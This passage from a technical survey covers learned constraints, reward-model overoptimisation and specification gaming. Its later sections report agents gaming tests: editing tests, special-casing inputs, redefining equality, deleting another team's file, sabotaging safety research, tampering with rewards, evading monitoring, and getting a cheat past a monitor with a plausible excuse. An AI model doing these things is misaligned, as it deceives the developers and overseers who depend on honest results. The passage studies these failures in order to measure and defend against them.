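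Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree at 10 metres per second and can only brake. If it slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. A car with brakes twice as strong needs 5 metres. A constraint learned from the first car would forbid the second from being 7 metres from the tree at that speed, even though the second car could stop in time.

Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile and a less agile vehicle driving around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the regions of inevitable collision they had calculated separately, and the region was larger for the less agile vehicle. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited. Adding more tasks would have taken a lot of computation, because the method trains a full policy for each one.

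Transfer therefore works best when the expert's vehicle can stop or turn almost instantly, because the learned region is nearly the same as the obstacle. Otherwise the constraint may be too cautious for another vehicle. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid, but they leave this for future work.

The learned region can be more useful than the original rule for a similar vehicle, because it includes the point at which braking has to start. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to train functions that keep a robot out of such regions.

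### Constraints from text

Adding unsafe examples should reduce the ambiguity, because they show what is forbidden. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tried this in a five-by-five grid described in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". Some demonstrations reached the goal safely, and others entered a danger zone. In the basic version, the learned constraint was a table giving the probability of violation for each room and move, so text appeared only in the room descriptions.

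With the learned constraint, an agent using a small language model committed no violations but reached the goal safely in only 20% of attempts. With a handwritten constraint, it had a 90% success rate and averaged 0.08 violations per attempt. The spread of the 20% figure over ten trials is consistent with two complete successes and eight complete failures. An agent that never moved would also commit no violations, so their absence is weak evidence that the learned constraint was accurate.

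Chua and colleagues may have made the constraint too strict by labelling every move in an unsafe demonstration as a violation, including harmless moves made before the agent reached the danger zone. Unsafe examples are also harder to obtain outside a game. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter without them.

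Partway through training, Chua and colleagues added a second danger zone. They updated the handwritten constraint by adding one more cell to its list, but the learned constraint needed new safe and unsafe demonstrations.

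## How does optimisation exploit a learned reward model?

Nobody can demonstrate the best answer to every question a chatbot might receive, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these preferences and fit a reward model to them. This is harder than learning what an expert avoids, because the reward model has to score every answer the policy might write, including kinds of answers that no judge has seen.

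### From choices to a training signal

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. A language model that has already learned from example answers serves as the starting policy. It writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks one. The reward model is a second language model that outputs a single number, *r*, for each answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

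P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities the same. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

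Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise:

average score − weight × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Developers add a KL penalty, which is an explicitly specified soft constraint, because they trust the learned score only near the data it was trained on.

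A large enough error in the score can outweigh the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/penalty weight), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million, but the reward model scores it 20 points above all the others, which score the same. This policy gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and about 2% of the time with a weight of 2. Real training might never try an answer that rare, so the outcome also depends on how thoroughly it searches.

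### Why search finds the errors

Selecting answers with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward model whose score is the true reward plus random noise. If both follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. The policy therefore improves less than its score does. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

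Quality falls only if the reward model's error grows as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better among those the judges compared, the reward model may learn to favour length. The policy then writes longer answers than any in the data, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping. The data has no comparisons of such long answers, so their scores are extrapolations. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

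Training can exploit an error in the reward model even if nothing in the system represents it as an error. In the method that Ono and colleagues use, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If an answer gets a high score it doesn't deserve, similar answers become more common. In their summarisation experiments, the measured reward rose while the true reward collapsed, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

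### The curves of 2022

Measuring this decline with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

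They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy alone, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With *d* = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

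Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it also fitted the results for up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the best-of-*n* formula. The true reward, *d*(1 − 0.1*d*), peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, and all the gain is gone at *d* = 10. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance:

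| Distance *d* | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

At *d* = 2, the two reward models look almost equally good, so a test near the starting policy would hardly distinguish them. The distances are only illustrative. Reaching *d* = 5 with best-of-*n* sampling would take about 200 billion answers, while the test with 60,000 answers reached only about *d* = 3.2.

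Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more comparisons also improved the gold score. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited the drift but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

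They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

The experiment measures how well small models copy a larger one, and leaves out any gap between the choices people record and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues also thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and advised caution in extrapolating the curves.

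Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, can produce a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods when GPT-4's judgements stood in for the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation therefore seems to come from learning preferences from limited data, whether or not a separate network stores them.

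### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. They prove an upper limit on the gain from *M* comparisons:

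gain ≤ *s* × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

Here *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because either the allowed drift or the amount of data can be the tighter constraint. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows slowly with the number of draws. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

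Independence is a strong assumption, because a comparison then gives no information about any other answer, whereas a real reward model generalises. Aouad and colleagues therefore checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A curve based on log *M* fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

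The theory also suggests that the amount the policy is allowed to drift should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This advice is untested in reinforcement learning, because the experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Failures in recent reward models

Some recent reward models give very high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that people would recognise as gibberish but a reward model would score highly. The model they tested ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The gibberish from two versions of the search scored 33.6 and 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. It beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of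 cases.

Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. The reward model handles typical nonsense correctly, so a test on random samples would not have revealed the problem. The search had no KL penalty and used a method designed to move away from ordinary language. Normal training with a penalty would probably not produce such text, because long passages of gibberish start with an extremely small probability. A person would also notice the failure immediately.

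Errors in plausible answers are harder to notice. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. Most are about law, policy and compliance, and in those pairs the two answers are nearly the same length, so a preference for long answers can't explain the results. They tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time overall, but much less often for some types of flaw. When the flawed answer was missing caveats it needed, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, and another 40%.

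The model that scored 21% got 99% right on another type in the same group, which covers flattery and excessive agreement with the user. Its 74% average over all types would hide both results. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since one with 20 billion parameters had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

Reward models trained on the same choices can also disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten models that shared a base network and training data, yet their scores for the same answer had variances of 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% preference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers found that constant shifts in a model's scores, which would be harmless, did not account for the disagreement.

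Errors in a reward model matter more once the policy starts to change. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could give very different rewards during training. Optimising a policy against one of them did not necessarily improve its score from another trained on the same data. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format changes, and that benchmark accuracy on fixed pairs of responses may not predict how useful a reward model is in training.

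### Ensembles

If reward models make different errors, combining several should help. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another answer 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6 against 5. Taking the lowest score favours the first answer by 5 to 1. Subtracting a tenth of the variance also favours it, by 5 to about 4.7.

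None of these rules helps if all three models give a bad answer a score of 9. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors. The vision networks would have the same weakness if they all mistook a mirror for a room. Ensembles worked better when their members were built on separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

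That means the best ensembles take a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that some researchers reduce this by giving several reward models a shared network with separate final layers, but this probably makes shared errors more likely. Disagreement between members can also predict error poorly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Gleave and Irving, who found only a weak relation between the two and attributed this partly to the members' shared base model.

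### Changing how the policy learns

Ono and colleagues propose a defence that needs only one reward model. An answer becomes more or less likely depending on whether it scores above or below its group's average, so they calculate how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse that verdict. A reward model's final layer multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights to produce the score. The smallest change in those weights that could reverse the verdict is:

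radius = |score − group average| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

The method then multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers each have features at a distance of 4 from the average. One scores 2 points above the average, so its radius is 2/4 = 0.5 and it keeps 80% of its influence. The other scores only 0.2 above, so its radius is 0.2/4 = 0.05 and the factor is −1, which means training makes that answer less likely instead of more.

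They tested this in full reinforcement learning. They also tested an ensemble of three reward models, which subtracts a multiple of the variance in the models' scores. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. Ordinary training already includes a KL penalty.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Radius method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
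| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started. The ensemble avoided most of that damage but did worse than ordinary training on every summarisation test. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. This may have put it at a disadvantage, although larger reward models didn't improve its result with Pythia 1B. The radius method beat all competing methods except in the summarisation test with Qwen 1.5B, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached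 78.3%.

The radius method still needs the KL penalty. When the penalty weight was very small, the true reward collapsed with or without the method. The method's advantage over ordinary training was largest when comparisons were scarce. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the gold judge, which developers don't have when they train against real human preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as a defence, which penalises the policy when a small change in its parameters would sharply change its average score. They argue that undeserved high scores often form narrow peaks, whereas good answers tend to have neighbours that are also good. Andersen and Matsubara penalise the slope of the residual for a similar reason, to discourage a network from doing well only at isolated points.

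This defence has also been tested in full training on the same instruction dataset. A policy with 3 billion parameters started with a win rate of 26.3%. Training raised it to 44.2% with no protection, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation instead. With 0.5 billion parameters, the difference was much smaller: 16.9% with the KL penalty and 18.5% with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method could make things worse if a reward model has a broad region of undeserved high scores, because training would favour that region.

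Tuning can matter as much as the choice of defence. Ackermann and colleagues report 62.2% for ordinary training with a KL penalty on summaries with Pythia 1B, while Ono and colleagues report 21.0%. The two papers share several authors and used the same gold reward model for this test. Their starting policies were also similar, at 17.8% and 15.7%, so the gap probably comes from the learned reward models or the training settings. The gap is about as large as the gain from the radius method in that test, so comparing defences across papers is risky.

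### Editing the reward model

Another option is to correct known errors in the reward model before training the policy. Liu and colleagues do this in HARVE by editing only the final layer's weights. Suppose a reward model's score is 2 × accuracy + 1 × polish. Removing the polish direction from the weights leaves 2 × accuracy, so polish no longer affects the score.

Real features aren't labelled, so the method has to find the direction for each type of flaw from examples. It takes pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer and averages the difference between the two answers' internal features. It repeats this for the three or four types of legal and policy flaw that the model handles worst, then removes those directions from the final weights without further training.

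The paper reports that editing raised accuracy on the targeted types by an average of 21.1 percentage points, though its figures for the eight individual models imply an average of about 24. On the other types, accuracy changed by less than five points and fell slightly for three models. The test pairs were new, but the targeted flaws were the same types as in the examples used for editing.

Liu and colleagues tested HARVE only on fixed pairs of answers, which show whether the edit corrects errors that someone has already identified. They did not train a policy against an edited reward model. A policy keeps producing new answers during training, so it could still exploit an error that none of the pairs covered.

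## How does optimisation exploit a written rule?

A hand-written test isn't learned from past comparisons, so it can't make the extrapolation errors that make a reward model unreliable. But a test can be right about everything it checks and still accept a bad output. Exploiting this is usually called specification gaming, which Anthropic describes as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit.

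Optimisation can exploit a written rule in two ways. If the rule's coverage is incomplete, it leaves some cases unchecked, and the output is wrong in those cases. If the rule's meaning is underdetermined, it may check every case, but the output can satisfy it under a reading its writer never intended. Checking more cases helps with incomplete coverage but can be useless against underdetermined meaning.

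### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a developer wants a function that recognises prime numbers and rewards any program that passes three tests: 7 is prime, 8 isn't, and 11 is. A program that returns true for every odd number passes, and so does one that returns true only for 7 and 11. If the developer adds a test that 9 isn't prime, the first program fails but the second still passes. The second fails a further test that 13 is prime, unless the program's writer can see the test and add 13 to the list. A list of memorised answers can pass any finite set of visible tests. The overfitted physics networks similarly satisfied their equation only near the collocation points.

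Cheating like this is hard to count, because honest programs pass the same tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this with tests that no honest program can pass. They started with 103 self-contained programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes a fault in a real software project. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

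- **One-off.** One expected answer is now wrong. A test might require that 7 is not prime.
- **Conflicting.** The correct test stays, and a copy with a different answer joins it. The function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The agents' instructions were to follow the written task, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed the tests had therefore violated the task.

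GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that checked for the tested input and returned the expected answer, wrote code that counted its own calls and returned a different answer the second time, or changed the meaning of "equals". In one case of the last method, an altered test required an error code to match two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four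 methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

These rates are for trained models given impossible tasks, and an agent with an honest way to pass would probably cheat less. The experiment also doesn't show what training on such tests would do. But if the tests were used as the reward, all four methods would receive full marks, so training would encourage them.

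A rule can also reward both an easy requirement and a hard one. Ackermann and colleagues describe rewards for mathematics that add a score for the right answer to a score for the right format, such as putting the answer inside a particular tag. Suppose each is worth 1 point, and a policy formats half its answers properly and gets a fifth of them right. Perfect formatting would raise its average reward by 0.5. To gain as much from correctness, it would have to get 70% of its answers right. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies can focus too much on the format, and that gradient regularisation prevents this. They also note that some developers have stopped using the KL penalty with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results.

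### Right labels from wrong concepts

Some systems combine a neural network, which recognises what is in an image, with written logical rules for drawing conclusions from what the network recognises. A simple example of such a rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

Imagine training a network on pairs of pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. Nobody tells the network which digit is in which picture. The only label is the XOR of the two digits, and the written rule calculates it from the network's readings. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

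| True digits | Correct label | Network's readings | XOR of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

All the labels are correct even though every reading is wrong. The table lists every possible case, so more examples of this kind could not reveal the mistake.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its internal concepts are not the intended ones. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the loss is already as low as it can go.

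They also prove a formula for the number of solutions, assuming that a picture fully determines its digits and that the digits fully determine the label. The formula counts the ways to reassign the digits that leave every training label correct. For XOR, a network that reads both pictures together can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the right label. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 solutions, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the network has to read each picture separately with the same classifier, the only solutions left are the intended reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

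The same formula shows how much various repairs would help in this example. The table gives the number of solutions left, including the intended one:

| Extra requirement | Pictures read together | Same classifier for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Different pairs must get different readings | 4 | 2 |
| The readings must also give the right AND | 4 | 1 |
| Someone labels the digits in one pair, 0 and 0 | 8 | 1 |

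The second row is reconstruction, where the network must redraw the pictures from its readings. This needs no extra labels, but it can't rule out the complete swap, because the swap loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and of labelling concepts directly.

The third row adds a second task, the AND of the two digits. AND is 1 only if both digits are 1, so a network that reads two 0s as two 1s now gets a label wrong. Similarly, a second task helped with demonstrations by ruling out a constraint that fitted the first task. However, a network that reads both pictures together can still confuse "0 and 1" with "1 and 0", because the two pairs have the same XOR and AND.

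*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. XOR gives the same result when both digits flip, so it can't be used to distinguish the original reading from the flipped one. In the paper's example, a network learns digits from a set of sums that all still hold if it swaps 1 and 2.

Enforcing a rule more strictly doesn't remove shortcuts, because a network that has taken a shortcut already obeys the rule. Marconato and colleagues analyse one system whose reasoning layer gives zero probability to any label that violates the rule, and two that use penalties instead. Some shortcuts affect all three, because they come mainly from the rule itself.

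A shortcut may do no harm until someone reuses the concepts a network has learned. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. An autonomous ambulance that reuses the network, with an extra rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency, may drive into people. In their experiments, shortcuts appeared even with large, unbiased datasets, and they found no remedy that worked widely.

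### A consistency rule for truth

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to find out what a language model knows. A model can repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain the correct answer. A method called contrast-consistent search trains a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Instead of labels, the probe relies on a written rule from probability theory that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

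Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined this method. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it creates one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, and training lowers this loss, summed over all questions:

loss = [P(yes) − (1 − P(no))]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

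The first term is the consistency rule. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would also satisfy the rule.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring this loss to zero. For example, a probe could set P(yes) to 1 and P(no) to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the opposite when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe has learned nothing about cats. Swapping true and false throughout also keeps the loss at zero, like the swapped digits in XOR, so the method needs reference answers to determine which of the probe's outputs means true.

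The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With unmodified prompts, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of them instead told "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

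In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. That result is a little less surprising because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the texts those views applied to.

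The consistency rule may have contributed little even when the method based on it worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard technique for identifying the direction in which data vary most made similar predictions without the rule. They point to earlier results in which this technique was 97–98% as effective as the consistency-based method. Both picked up the most prominent feature in the activations, which was sometimes whether a statement was true.

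### How often agents cheat now

The most recent comparison of language-model agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

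| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which extends to around GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at one end and almost to Gemini 4 Neon's at the other. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The rates also can't show whether OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-5's 76%, because that figure comes from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks had no honest solution, while Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary.

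Models that rarely cheat in one setting may cheat more in another. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked whether models cheated in its cybersecurity tests by going outside the permitted scope or breaking the rules. It used a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated at least sometimes. When asked afterwards about the cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time.

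Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

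In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests just gets worse at coding, or whether the habit spreads beyond coding tests. They gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, then trained it on coding environments they knew to be vulnerable, taken from Anthropic's production training. One exploit made the test program quit early with the code that signals success.

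The model learned to cheat on tests, and its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

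This experiment gave the model knowledge of the exploits, which ordinary training might not do. But IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes exploits that emerged as models improved, without any instruction to cheat.

Anthropic followed up in August 2026 with a model the size of its Opus models, which the company had trained on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. They concluded that it was willing to do harm to get a high reward on the task at hand. Both studies found that cheating in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour, but the form it takes seems to depend on the model and the training.

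The conclusion about the 2026 model concerns its motive, which is separate from whether it cheats. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward-seeking and cheating can each occur without the other. A simple game-playing program can exploit its score without any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might see that it could cheat on a test but do the task properly because it expects the grader to catch it. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence about how such a model would behave if it expected no one to check.

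Training on written checks doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking that teaches a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then measures whose preferences the model follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce their effect.

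Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid showed some agents a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 94% of them cheated too. When these agents moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

### Which repairs work

The most direct fix is to hide the tests, since an agent can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen. Zhong and colleagues found that this cut cheating on their SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't block the other three ways of cheating.

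Hidden tests would probably protect less in reinforcement learning than in this experiment, because a policy can find an exploit by trial and error without reading the tests. For example, a program that makes the test run quit early works regardless of what the tests contain.

Rewriting the instructions takes much less work, but the effect varies widely by model and benchmark. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with strict ones, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. The strict wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. With o3, the strict wording cut the cheating rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

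Agents may also cheat because they have no other way to finish. In the standard setup, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to try again. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

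Developers can also repair or remove the training environments that reward cheating. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do so after its agents misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. It had also added a pre-release test that, much like the tasks in ImpossibleBench, has no permitted solution. But it warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Another approach leaves the faulty tests alone and changes what the model learns from them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks the model to cheat. In one experiment, a model trained this way on examples of test cheating did not learn to cheat unprompted. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that similar wording, which presented cheating as acceptable during training, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour even though the model still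 learned to cheat. This probably works because a model that cheats on request is following instructions. Inoculation prompting doesn't make the reward more accurate, so training still rewards programs that don't solve the problem.

Some developers will prefer to catch cheats afterwards with a second model. Zhong and colleagues' monitors detected 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent's task was to replace outdated database settings, but the altered test passed only if the outdated ones took priority. The agent gave the outdated settings priority and explained that this preserved backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

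Catching a cheat may also not stop other agents from copying it if they have already seen it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

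## What happens when rules and learned judges are compared in the same training setup?

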